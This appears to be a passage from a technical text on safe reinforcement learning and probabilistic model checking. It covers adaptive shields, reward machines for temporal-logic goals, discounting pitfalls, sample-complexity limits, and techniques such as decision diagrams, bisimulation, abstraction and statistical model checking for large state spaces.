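Brorholt and colleagues estimate the probabilities while the agent is learning. They also assume that the possible transitions are known. Every 1,000 episodes, the program updates the probability intervals from the agent's experience, and PRISM computes a new shield. By default, the shield uses linearly updating intervals, looks 100 steps ahead, and blocks actions with a worst-case risk above 0.05. If every action exceeds that limit, it allows those whose risk is within 0.01 of the lowest.

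A strict early shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. The agent therefore ignores the shield on 5% of steps, when it explores by choosing at random among all actions. If it explored only allowed actions, it would stop looking for other routes once the shield allowed one, and it would miss better routes in two of the five environments. Training is therefore never fully shielded, and a 100-step episode contains five of these random choices on average.

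The environments had between 202 and 2,000 states:

- In "aircraft", the agent has to keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.
- In "antlion", it has to get around a predator and may slip towards it.
- In "sinkholes", it has to avoid holes on the way to several goals.
- In "crossroads", it chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps.
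- In "gravity", it earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing.

The researchers ran every configuration 100 times and compared an agent using the adaptive shield with an unshielded agent and with an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. In most environments, the agent with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as the agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

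In "gravity", the unshielded agent's final strategy crashed in 99.2% of episodes, although the agent had been penalized for crashing. The adaptive shield reduced this to about 4%, but the average reward fell from 30.35 to 8.27. The shield with the true probabilities had a similar crash rate of 4.5% and a reward of 19.86, so not knowing the probabilities reduced the achievable reward by more than half.

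How far the shield looked ahead made a large difference in two environments:

| Steps ahead | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

In "aircraft", the final strategy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit for a single action. The other plane's random movements take a lot of data to learn, so usually no action met the limit and the shield allowed the least risky ones. Frequently visited states had narrower intervals, so they looked safer than unfamiliar ones. This kept the agent on its first route even if a safer one existed. An optimistic shield, which uses the most favourable probabilities in each interval, lets the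 agent explore more at first.

Each new shield also changes the problem the agent is learning to solve, so the convergence argument for a fixed shield does not apply. In three environments, rewards dropped after the first update and then recovered. No update schedule was best in every environment. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the average reward in "sinkholes" from 57 to 79, but in "antlion" it lowered the reward from 5.3 to −10.7 and doubled the share of unsafe episodes.

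## Turning a temporal-logic goal into a reward

A shield limits what an agent can do, but the agent still learns its task from a reward. Designers usually write this reward by hand, and a small mistake can make some unintended behaviour earn more reward than doing the task. They can specify the task more precisely with a temporal-logic formula. Without the transition probabilities, a model checker cannot compute the best strategy for the formula, but a program can translate the formula into a reward for an ordinary learning algorithm.

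### Reward machines

The robot in the LTL example has to visit rooms A and B, and an automaton records which rooms it has visited. A program can train an agent on this goal without building the whole product of MDP and automaton in advance. After each step, the program updates the automaton based on the robot's location and gives the agent both the location and the automaton state. It gives a reward of 1 when the automaton enters "both visited". Q-learning then keeps separate estimates for the depot with only A visited and the depot with only B visited, so the agent can learn to drive to the room it hasn't visited.

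An automaton that gives rewards in this way is a reward machine. It has a set of states, an initial state, and two functions that take the current machine state and the latest MDP transition. One function returns the next machine state, and the other returns the reward.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show why the reward needs memory. A car should visit a petrol station exactly once. It can stay where it is or drive to the station and back. A car that makes one trip and then stays forever has the same long-run average reward as a car that never leaves, because a single trip doesn't affect the average. So no reward that depends only on the current transition can make the correct strategy the only optimal one, even if the designer knows all the probabilities. A reward machine that counts visits can give a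 reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one.

Building the machine is usually quick. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) translates each agent's goal for finite runs into such an automaton and reports that existing tools take milliseconds for typical formulas. If there is no formula, the agent can try to infer the machine from the rewards it receives. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) does this for noisy rewards and proves that the agent's strategy becomes optimal in the limit.

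### How discounting changes the goal

The commuter example showed that discounting can change which strategy is best. The same happens in the retry example, where going directly succeeds with probability 0.6 and always taking the detour with probability 0.8. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a discount factor $\gamma$, going directly is worth $0.6\gamma$. Each round of the detour takes two steps, so its value $d$ satisfies

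$$d = \gamma^2(0.4 + 0.5\,d), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d = \frac{0.4\,\gamma^2}{1-0.5\,\gamma^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.85$, the direct route has a value of 0.51 and the detour 0.45, so an agent that learns perfectly chooses the route that succeeds less often. The two values are equal at about $\gamma = 0.897$, so at 0.9 the detour has a slightly higher value.

A higher discount factor solves the problem here, but no value is high enough for every model. Suppose each attempt from B leads to the goal with probability 0.04, to failure with probability 0.01, and otherwise back to A. This slower detour still succeeds with probability 0.8:

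| Discount factor | Direct | Detour | Slower detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.510 | 0.452 | 0.092 |
| 0.9 | 0.540 | 0.545 | 0.141 |
| 0.99 | 0.594 | 0.769 | 0.569 |
| 0.999 | 0.599 | 0.797 | 0.769 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) describe a four-state problem in which the agent should reach a target. They prove that for any discounted reward machine, there are transition probabilities under which the strategy that earns the most reward is not the one most likely to reach the target. This holds even if the reward depends on the whole history.

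Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that a discount factor very close to 1 also makes learning slow and often unstable, and that the necessary value depends on the unknown probabilities.

Discounting does not change the ranking of strategies if every episode has the same length and the agent receives its reward only at the end, because every success is then multiplied by the same factor.

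### Goals that never end

Some goals, such as visiting a room infinitely often, are never complete, so the program can't wait until the end to give a reward. Early work therefore derived rewards from a deterministic Rabin automaton. The program chose one of the automaton's pairs of sets, then gave a reward for visiting the set that a run must visit infinitely often and a penalty for visiting the other.

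*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) shows how this goes wrong. ("Omega-regular" goals are a slightly larger class that includes everything LTL can express.) In its example, a robot starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid and has to settle forever in either of the two neighbouring corners while avoiding the opposite one. The action "go" moves it to one of the two adjacent corners, and "rest" leaves it in place. The robot can always succeed by going once and then resting.

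But the automaton has a separate pair for each good corner, and the reward comes from only one pair. If the robot lands in the other good corner, it earns more by moving on, which can take it to the forbidden corner. If "go" moves the robot in either of the two directions with equal probability, its chance of success falls from 1 to 2/3.

Hahn and colleagues avoid this with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. A Büchi automaton accepts a run that takes accepting transitions infinitely often, so there is only one set to reward. Deterministic Büchi automata can't express every LTL goal, but allowing a limited form of guessing fixes this. For `F G a`, which requires `a` to hold forever from some point on, the automaton begins in a waiting state. At any step, the agent can guess that `a` will hold from now on, which moves the automaton to its deterministic part. There, each step with `a` is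 accepting and any step without `a` causes permanent rejection. The guess is an extra action, and the agent learns when to take it. In the grid, the robot can make its guess in whichever good corner it reaches.

Giving a reward of 1 for every accepting transition and maximising the average can favour the wrong strategy. A strategy that is certain to accept once every ten steps meets the goal with probability 1 but averages only 0.1 per step. A strategy with a 0.5 probability of accepting at every step and a 0.5 probability of never accepting meets the goal with probability only 0.5, yet its expected average is 0.5 per step.

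### A chance of termination

To make frequency irrelevant, Hahn and colleagues add a final state and a parameter $\zeta$ between 0 and 1. Each accepting transition leads to the final state with probability $1-\zeta$ and otherwise continues as before. The agent's task is to reach the final state. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1, however rare they are, while a run with only $k$ of them reaches it with probability $1-\zeta^k$, which approaches 0 as $\zeta$ approaches 1.

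For a given strategy, let $a$ be the probability of meeting the original goal and $p(\zeta)$ the probability of reaching the final state. Let $f$ be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into a set of states that it never leaves. Then

$$a \;\le\; p(\zeta) \;\le\; a + (1-\zeta)\,f.$$

If, for every memoryless strategy in the product, $(1-\zeta)f$ is smaller than the gap between the best strategy and the next best, then no worse strategy can be more likely to reach the final state than the best one. So when $\zeta$ is above some threshold, a strategy that is optimal for reaching the final state is also optimal for the LTL goal. If some strategy meets the goal with probability 1, any $\zeta$ works in theory.

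In practice, a low $\zeta$ can still cause trouble. Hahn and colleagues tested a model that offers a choice between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions all along but ends where there are none. The second has none until its end, where they continue forever. If the first chain has 20 accepting transitions and $\zeta = 0.5$, a run along it reaches the final state with probability 0.999999, which an agent cannot distinguish from 1 with any realistic number of samples. With $\zeta = 0.99$, the probability is only 0.18. They trained an agent for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of $\zeta$. At low values, the agent rated the two chains equally and chose at random, so it succeeded half the time. At higher values, it always chose correctly.

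They also tested 20 other models, written in the PRISM language, with 3 to 122 states. For each model, a model checker with access to the probabilities confirmed the maximum probability that the agent had learned.

A high $\zeta$ makes the reward rare, because a run needs $1/(1-\zeta)$ accepting transitions on average before it reaches the final state. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) describes a method that gives smaller rewards more often. As Alur and colleagues describe it, the method discounts steps with a reward by a factor $\gamma_1$ and does not discount the others. If each accepting transition gives a reward of $1-\gamma_1$, the total after $k$ of them is $1-\gamma_1^k$, the same as the chance of termination with $\zeta = \gamma_1$. In the retry example, staying at the goal forever then gives a total reward of 1, so the values of the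 two routes are 0.6 and 0.8, their true probabilities. A related method also discounts the steps without a reward, by a factor closer to 1.

For all of these methods, the parameter must exceed a threshold that depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues asked whether any translation could avoid this, and Le and colleagues found one that uses average rewards. Their reward machine selects some accepting end components, each with one fixed action per state. Only runs that eventually stay in one of these components and take its fixed actions earn an average reward of 1, so visiting accepting states more often doesn't increase the average. The translation doesn't depend on the probabilities, and the full version doesn't require knowing which transitions are possible. The algorithm learns the strategy by solving a series of discounted problems.

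Kazemi and colleagues present a method for agents that cannot restart after each episode. It requires a goal that doesn't depend on any finite beginning of the run, such as "visit A infinitely often", and an environment in which every state is reachable from every other. This excludes a robot that can break down permanently. Even in a suitable environment, the automaton may have states it can't leave, so they construct a reward machine that avoids this problem. In their experiments, the method reliably found optimal strategies, including on problems where earlier methods failed.

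| Reward | What an optimal strategy for it achieves |
|---|---|
| Discounted reward for reaching a target | Possibly not the highest probability, whatever the discount |
| Termination with probability $1-\zeta$ | The best probability for any LTL goal, if $\zeta$ is above an unknown threshold |
| Two discount factors | The same, with a threshold for the discount |
| Average reward from Le and colleagues' machine | The best probability for any LTL goal |

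### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

Even with a correct reward, the agent may need arbitrarily long to find a good strategy. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use the standard definition of efficient learning. For any error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the algorithm must find a strategy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of samples may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. They prove that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula only if one can always tell within some fixed number of steps whether a run satisfies the formula.

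Their argument uses two MDPs. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions and wants to reach a good state. In the first MDP, one action leads to the good state with probability $p$, and the other leads to a bad state with probability $p$. In the second MDP, the two actions are swapped. In both, the agent stays in the start state with probability $1-p$ and can try again. Always choosing the action that can lead to the good state therefore succeeds with probability 1. For any strategy, the success probabilities in the two MDPs add up to 1, so no strategy is close to optimal in both.

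Until the agent leaves the starting state, it has no information about which MDP it is in. After $N$ samples, the probability that it has seen nothing useful is at least $(1-p)^N$, and in that case it can only guess. To keep the failure probability at most $\delta$ in both MDPs, it needs

$$\tfrac12(1-p)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, this is 161 samples if $p = 0.01$ and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough. A simulator that can start from any state doesn't help.

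The same construction works for every other formula without a fixed horizon, because each has some pattern that the run can repeat for any length of time while the outcome remains open. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal strategy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

Alur and colleagues independently proved the result for safety goals and traced the difficulty to small errors in the probabilities. Suppose an action keeps the agent in a safe state with probability 1. If the true probability is 0.999999 instead, the chance of staying safe forever drops from 1 to 0. But a discounted reward with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.01 for each safe step falls only from 1 to about 0.9999. This is why algorithms for discounted rewards can offer guarantees that are impossible for LTL.

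### Ways around the result

**One option is to set a time limit.** In the two-MDP example with $p$ equal to one in a million, even the best strategy has only about a 0.0001 chance of reaching the good state within 100 steps. Choosing the wrong action therefore lowers the chance of success by at most about 0.0001, so the agent doesn't need to find the rare transition. Yang and colleagues prove that all goals with a fixed horizon are efficiently learnable.

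Another solution is to assume more about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) measures how long a run takes to reveal its long-term behaviour by its recurrence time $T$, the number of steps after which, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the run has entered a set of states it can never leave and visited each state in that set twice. Given $T$, the paper's algorithm needs only a polynomial number of samples. It treats actions that have not been tested enough as if they were certain to lead to success, so the agent keeps trying them until it has enough data.

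The required number of samples is still large. The grid example has 12 product states, four actions and a recurrence time of 19. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state, and guarantees only a strategy within $6\varepsilon = 0.3$ of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and every strategy it returned was optimal, so the formula probably gives a far larger number of samples than necessary.

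If $T$ is unknown, a lower bound on all positive transition probabilities gives an upper bound on it. In the grid, the smallest probability is 0.2, which gives a bound of about 22 billion steps instead of 19. Knowing the minimum probability makes learning possible in principle, but a direct estimate of the recurrence time is much more useful.

One option is to change the meaning of the formula. Geometric LTL, a 2017 proposal mentioned by Yang and colleagues, gives each temporal operator a random time limit. If the limit for "reach the goal" expires with probability 0.15 at each step, the chance of success equals the discounted reward with $\gamma = 0.85$. The best strategy in the retry example is then to go directly. Perez and colleagues warn that discounted versions of LTL can differ significantly in meaning from the original.

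A user who wants to keep the original goal can also accept a weaker guarantee. Some algorithms run for a given time and return a bound on how far their strategy might be from optimal, but the bound can be as high as 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. Le and colleagues prove that an agent can learn an optimal strategy for any LTL goal in the limit, but how long this will take can't be known in advance.

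### Speeding up learning with model-checked values

A reward that arrives only on acceptance gives the agent little guidance early in training. Potential-based shaping adds intermediate rewards without changing which strategies are optimal. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a run from $s_0$ to $s_n$, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$, because all the terms in between cancel. The first part vanishes if the run continues forever or ends in a state with potential 0. Every strategy's total then changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. A plain bonus for reaching a promising state lacks this property, since the agent could collect it repeatedly by going in circles.

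*RewardFlow* (2026) notes that the theorem doesn't prescribe where the potential comes from. One source is a model checker. Suppose the robot's real building has thousands of positions, but the designer has a coarse model with only a depot, two rooms and a breakdown state. Its best chance of visiting both rooms is 0.81 at the start, 0.9 after one room, and 0 after an early breakdown. The program finds the coarse state for each real position and uses its value as the potential. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra rewards are:

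| Event | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Moving around before visiting any room | −0.0081 |
| Reaching the first room | 0.081 |
| Breaking down before the first room | −0.81 |

The robot now receives feedback long before it completes the task. If the coarse model is wrong, the feedback may mislead the robot for a while, but the optimal strategies remain the same. A shield needs a much more accurate model, because its guarantee depends on the model being right.

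Shaping also preserves the optimal strategy when discounting has made it the wrong one. In the retry example with $\gamma = 0.85$, going directly remains optimal even if the potentials are the true success probabilities, because shaping lowers the value of both routes by the same amount. The designer therefore has to correct the discounting separately.

The potential can also depend on the automaton state alone, for instance its distance from acceptance. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) extends this to agents with unreliable sensors by averaging the potential over the possible automaton states. If the robot believes it has visited one room with probability 0.7 and none with probability 0.3, its potential is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.873$.

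The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning, and a poorly chosen potential can make learning worse. *RECREG* (2026) compares two kinds of potential-based shaping in a grid world with bombs. With potentials derived automatically from the reward machine, one learning algorithm became slightly unstable and settled on a suboptimal strategy. Another learned the safest possible strategy, which earned no reward. A variant called cycle-based shaping improved the results of both algorithms.

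## When the state space becomes too large

A model checker can only solve a model that it can store. The full Orchard game is small by this standard. The fruit on the four trees, the raven's distance and the result of the throw allow at most $5^4 \times 6 \times 7 = 26{,}250$ combinations, and a game can reach 22,469 of them. Volk and colleagues mention larger sizes in the comments of their PRISM file, with ten pieces of fruit per tree and a raven nine steps away, which allow $11^4 \times 10 \times 7 = 1{,}024{,}870$ combinations.

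Adding trees enlarges the state space more than adding fruit. The table gives the numbers of reachable states and transitions for four versions, counted by hand. The last column is based on an assumed 16 bytes per transition, 8 for the probability and 8 for the target state's index.

| Trees | Fruit per tree | Raven's distance | States | Transitions | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 22,469 | 45,000 | 0.7 MB |
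| 5 | 4 | 5 | 128,089 | 270,000 | 4.3 MB |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 936,969 | 1.9 million | 31 MB |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 644,531,189 | 1.5 billion | 24 GB |

A fifth tree adds a few lines to the PRISM file but multiplies the number of states by almost six. Researchers call this growth state-space explosion.

Model checking can be efficient in theory and still fail in practice because the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the model's description. Linear programming solves an MDP in time polynomial in the number of states, but a description with $n$ yes-no variables can define $2^n$ states. A faster solver does not change this, because just listing the states takes exponential time.

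The easiest remedy is to write a smaller model. PRISM's developers advise users to look for variables with unnecessarily large ranges, to use formulas instead of variables that depend entirely on others, and to start with as few components as possible. Storm can also avoid enlarging the model when a property limits an accumulated quantity, such as the number of rounds in a game. To find the chance of winning Orchard within 20 rounds, a modeller could add a round counter, but this would multiply the number of possible combinations of variable values by 21. Storm instead solves a series of problems on the original model, as Hensel and colleagues explain.

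### What the tools can handle

On a typical PC, PRISM's default engine can normally handle models with $10^7$ to $10^8$ states. With a more compact representation, PRISM has solved some case studies with $10^{10}$ or $10^{11}$ states. The default engine keeps ordinary lists with one number per state. Each list takes 0.8 GB for $10^8$ states and would take 800 GB for $10^{11}$.

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, the report on the 2023 edition of the QComp competition, measured how well tools build complete state spaces. The organisers tested the tools on 229 benchmark instances, using a computer with 16 cores and 128 GB of memory and a time limit of 30 minutes. For 25 of the instances, no tool could build the state space. Of the other 204, Storm's main engine built 202 and the Modest toolset 194. The Modest toolset was almost always the fastest single-core engine. An experimental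 engine in Momba, a Python library for JANI models, used all the cores and was on average 9.1 times as fast as its single-core version.

The same report compared tools on turn-based games, which the tools solve by value iteration, much as they solve MDPs. Each tool had one core, 8 GB of memory and ten minutes. "Explicit" means the tool lists states one by one, and "symbolic" means it uses the decision diagrams described below. Tempest is the shield tool built on Storm.

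| Game | States | PRISM-games, explicit | PRISM-games, symbolic | Tempest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe navigation | 17,052,941 | Out of time | 111 s | Out of time |
| Investors | 14,569,251 | Out of memory | 63 s | 171 s |
| Avoid | 1,436,404 | Out of time | 241 s | 13 s |
| ManyMec | 75,002 | Out of time | Out of time | 99 s |

The number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty. Symbolic PRISM-games solved a game with 17 million states in under two minutes but could not solve one with 75,002. That time is for ordinary value iteration, without an error guarantee.

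### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram stores a set of states as a graph of yes-no tests on the bits of the variables. Each path through the graph ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". If two branches continue in the same way, they share nodes. A multi-terminal diagram has numbers at the ends of its paths, so it can also store transitions. Its tests cover the bits of the current and next states, and each path ends in the probability of that transition.

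For the full Orchard game, Storm stores the 22,469 states in a decision diagram with 88 nodes and the 44,954 transitions in one with 946 nodes. The diagrams are this small because the game's rules are regular. For example, moving the raven has the same effect however much fruit is left, so the transition diagram can describe the move once instead of thousands of times.

Whether this works can depend on the order of the tests. If a command leaves $n$ yes-no variables unchanged, the diagram has to check that each new value equals the old one. Testing each new value directly after the old one takes $3n+2$ nodes. Testing all the old values first takes $3 \cdot 2^n - 1$ nodes, because the diagram needs a separate branch for every combination of them. For $n = 20$, the first order needs 62 nodes and the second more than three million. PRISM takes the order of its variables from the model file,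 and its developers recommend placing related variables close together and variables that affect most of the others near the start.

Decision diagrams also do badly if the model contains many different probabilities, because branches that end in different numbers cannot share nodes. The computed values cause the same trouble. A model may have only a few distinct probabilities, yet almost every state can have a different chance of success, and the diagram for these values may then be larger than a plain list. PRISM's *Computation engines* describes three ways to combine the two representations:

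- The MTBDD engine uses diagrams for both the transitions and the values. It can handle the largest models, but its performance is unpredictable.
- The hybrid engine, the default, uses a diagram for the transitions and a list for the values.
- The sparse engine builds a diagram first and then converts it into an ordinary table. It is usually a little faster than the hybrid engine, but the models have to be about ten times smaller.

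PRISM's explicit engine uses no diagrams. It is often the best choice when the variables allow a huge number of combinations but the system can reach only a small fraction of them. A user in the PRISM forum thread *Explicit engine* had a model with 180,955 states that only this engine could build. According to the reply, the other three engines first construct a diagram for all possible combinations, then work out which ones are reachable.

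### Merging states that behave alike

In Orchard, a position with four apples and two cherries offers the same prospects as one with two apples and four cherries, if the other trees are the same. Bisimulation minimisation finds such states and merges them. Two states can be merged if they have the same labels and rewards, and if every action in one has a counterpart in the other with the same probability of moving to each group of merged states.

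If only the number of pieces on each tree matters, not the kind of fruit, the 625 combinations in the full game reduce to 70. All 624 lost positions merge into one. Volk and colleagues report that bisimulation removes 95% of the states in total without changing the chance of winning.

The result depends on the labels. To find the probability of collecting all the cherries, the user has to give cherries their own label, and the model checker can no longer treat them as interchangeable with apples. Hensel and colleagues point out two further drawbacks. The method preserves a whole class of properties, so it can keep distinctions that a particular query does not need. It also usually requires the complete model, which may be too large to build. Storm can reduce the second problem by computing the groups on a decision diagram, and the merged model is then often small enough to store in ordinary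 tables.

### Building only part of the model

A query may depend mainly on a small part of the model. Partial exploration builds states as needed and keeps a lower and an upper bound on each state's value. An unexplored state could have any value, so its bounds are 0 and 1. The algorithm simulates runs towards the states that most affect the remaining uncertainty, adds those states, and updates the bounds. It stops when the bounds for the initial state are close enough.

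If no strategy can reach the unexplored part with probability greater than 0.001, the two bounds differ by at most 0.001. This works even for some infinite models, such as the Orchard game with an unlimited round counter. The game can last more than 100 rounds only if the raven comes up at most four times in 100 throws, which has a probability of about 0.00009. A model checker can therefore ignore everything after round 100 and still compute the probability of winning to within 0.0001.

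Partial exploration fails if the probability is spread thinly over very many states. QComp 2023 included Ragtimer, which builds part of the state space of a chemical reaction network and computes a lower bound on the probability of a rare event. For a system with two reactions, the bound was $3.0 \times 10^{-7}$, close to the true value of $3.06 \times 10^{-7}$. For one with six reactions, the bound was $2.8 \times 10^{-18}$, which is correct but too far below the true value of $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ to be useful.

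According to Storm's *Engines*, the tool's exploration engine supports only discrete-time models and reachability, and is most suitable when the user needs little precision.

### Abstraction and refinement

Bisimulation merges only states that behave alike, while abstraction also merges states that behave differently and then bounds how much this could affect the answer.

In the small Orchard game, the players win with probability 0.571 if they play well. If we treat each round as one step and record only the total amount of fruit and the raven's distance, the group "two pieces left" includes both positions with one apple and one cherry and positions with two pieces of the same fruit. The players are better off with one of each, because three of the four die faces then let them pick a fruit, compared with two faces when both pieces are the same.

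In game-based abstraction, a second player decides which of these positions the group stands for whenever a run enters it. The model checker solves the resulting game twice:

- If the second player works against the players, their chance of winning is $13/24$, or about 0.542.
- If the second player helps them, it is $75/128$, or about 0.586.

The correct answer lies between these values. If a user only needs to know whether the players can win at least half the time, the abstraction is already precise enough. Otherwise, the model checker refines it by splitting a group. Here, separating "one of each" from "two of a kind" gives the exact value of 0.571.

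Storm derives the groups directly from the PRISM or JANI file, so it never builds the full model, which may be infinite. It repeatedly calls a separate program, a satisfiability solver, to work out which groups can follow which. Hensel and colleagues note that these calls are often the slowest part. The method also fails if the bounds are still too far apart when there are almost as many groups as original states.

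### Solving parts separately

Compositional methods solve the parts of a model one at a time and combine the results. Suppose a robot has to cross 100 identical floors with 10,000 states each. The complete model has a million states, but if every floor has one entrance and one exit, the model checker needs to solve only one floor. If the robot can cross it with probability 0.999, it can cross all 100 with probability $0.999^{100}$, or about 0.905.

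A floor with two exits is harder, because the best way to cross it depends on what comes after it. Suppose one strategy reaches the left exit with probability 0.9 and never the right one, while another reaches each exit with probability 0.5. If the robot's later chance of success is 0.8 from the left exit and 0.2 from the right, the first strategy is better, with an overall chance of success of 0.72 compared with 0.5. If the later chances are 0.6 and 0.8, the second is better, with 0.7 compared with 0.54. The model checker therefore has to keep every useful trade-off between the exits, which together form the Pareto curve described in the section on goals. With many exits, there can be too many trade-offs to store. Two 2024 papers in Storm's list of publications use Pareto curves in this way.

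Components that run in parallel are harder to handle. Three machines with 1,000 states each can have a billion joint states. The user can analyse the machines separately if they don't affect one another. Otherwise, each analysis needs an assumption about what the other machines might do, and a cautious assumption gives a pessimistic result.

### Disks and graphics cards

Value iteration goes through the transitions in the same order in every round, so a program can read them from disk in blocks. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2020), in *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, describe reading from disk as a distinguishing feature of mcsta. This method suits large models with too little structure for decision diagrams, but it is slow. Reading the 24 GB of transitions for the ten-tree Orchard game at 2 GB per second takes 12 seconds, so 1,000 rounds would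 take more than three hours.

A graphics card can update many states at once in ordinary value iteration, because each new estimate depends only on estimates from the previous round. But the card usually has less memory than the computer, and the program loses the advantage of using each new estimate as soon as it is computed.

Better hardware only postpones the problem. A thousand times as much memory is enough for about ten more yes-no variables.

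### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking replaces the full computation with simulation. The program generates random runs and reports the fraction that meet the requirement. It stores only the current state and the next one, so it can handle models whose full state space wouldn't fit in memory. PRISM has a statistical engine, and the Modest toolset includes a separate statistical model checker called modes.

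Hoeffding's inequality, which gave intervals for unknown transition probabilities in the section on training, also gives the number of runs. For an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating how often a fixed Orchard strategy wins, to within 0.01 and with 95% confidence, takes $\ln 40 / 0.0002$, or 18,445 games, whether there are four trees or ten. Reducing the chance of a larger error from one in 20 to one in a million only raises this to 72,544 games, about four times as many. Reducing the margin of error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 100 times as many games at the same confidence level.

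The result is weaker than one from a sound algorithm such as interval iteration, whose answer is always within the stated error, apart from rounding. Budde and colleagues point out that with 95% confidence, one in twenty results may be wrong, and the output does not indicate which. A user who checks 100 requirements this way could get up to five wrong answers on average. Choosing a smaller $\delta$ lowers this limit. Requirements without a time limit cause another difficulty, because a run that has not yet reached its target might still do so later.

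Estimating the probability of a rare event takes far more runs. Suppose the true probability of a failure is $10^{-9}$ and the user wants an error of at most $10^{-10}$. Hoeffding's inequality gives about $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ runs. A calculation that takes the small probability into account still gives roughly 400 billion.

Importance sampling and importance splitting reduce the number of simulation runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Importance sampling makes the event more likely in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Importance splitting copies runs that come close to the event. QComp 2023 tested both on a model with three queues. The probability that the second queue reaches six entries before it empties is $9.23 \times 10^{-10}$. After one minute, DFTRES, which uses importance sampling, estimated $9.2 \times 10^{-10}$ with a very small margin of error.

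Another test on the same model estimated the probability that the queue reaches six entries within 565 time units, even if it empties in between. The correct answer is $9.0 \times 10^{-8}$. After 30 minutes, DFTRES gave $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ with a margin of $0.5 \times 10^{-8}$, so its 95% confidence interval was far below the correct value. The tool modes, using importance splitting, gave $9.1 \times 10^{-8}$. A likely explanation is that DFTRES rarely simulated the most important runs, and its margin of error reflects only the runs it did simulate.

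**Unresolved choices** are a problem because a simulator needs a rule for making them. If the commuter from the first example tosses a coin every time they are at home, they get to work with probability $0.64/0.7$, or about 0.914. This is neither the best value, 0.95, nor the worst, 0.9. In a network protocol, random choices would probably miss the one order of events that causes a failure.

There are too many strategies to test them all, but a program can search for a good one with reinforcement learning and then estimate its value with new runs. The estimate gives a lower bound on the best probability, at the chosen confidence level, but does not show how much better another strategy could be.

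### Shields for large models

Computing a shield requires the risk of each action but not the agent's reward, so the model can leave out much of the task. Jansen and colleagues, for example, left the dots out of their Pac-Man model. If the missing variables have no effect on risk, leaving them out doesn't change the shield.

If the omitted details do have an effect, the guarantee covers only the smaller model. Suppose a forklift's braking manoeuvre fails with probability 0.01 on a dry floor and 0.2 on a wet one, and the floor is wet 20% of the time. A model without the floor's condition gives an average risk of $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.048$. A shield with a limit of 0.05 then allows the manoeuvre even on a wet floor, where the risk is four times the limit. The designer can use the worst case of 0.2 instead, which is safe but less permissive, because the shield then blocks the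 manoeuvre on dry floors too.

Another option is to compute the risks while the agent is running, over a fixed number of steps from the current state. The model checker then builds only the states that the agent can reach within those steps. The shield guarantees nothing beyond those steps. For example, a shield with a ten-step lookahead would treat it as safe to enter a one-way corridor that ends in a pit after 12 steps. It would detect the pit two steps later, when the agent could no longer turn back.

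A short lookahead is enough if it always covers the time between danger becoming unavoidable and the danger occurring. In the hot water tank, three seconds are enough because the valve never stays locked for longer, but in the gravity-well experiment of Brorholt and colleagues, six steps were far too few. A longer lookahead means the shield has to examine more states before each decision, which may take longer than the agent can wait.

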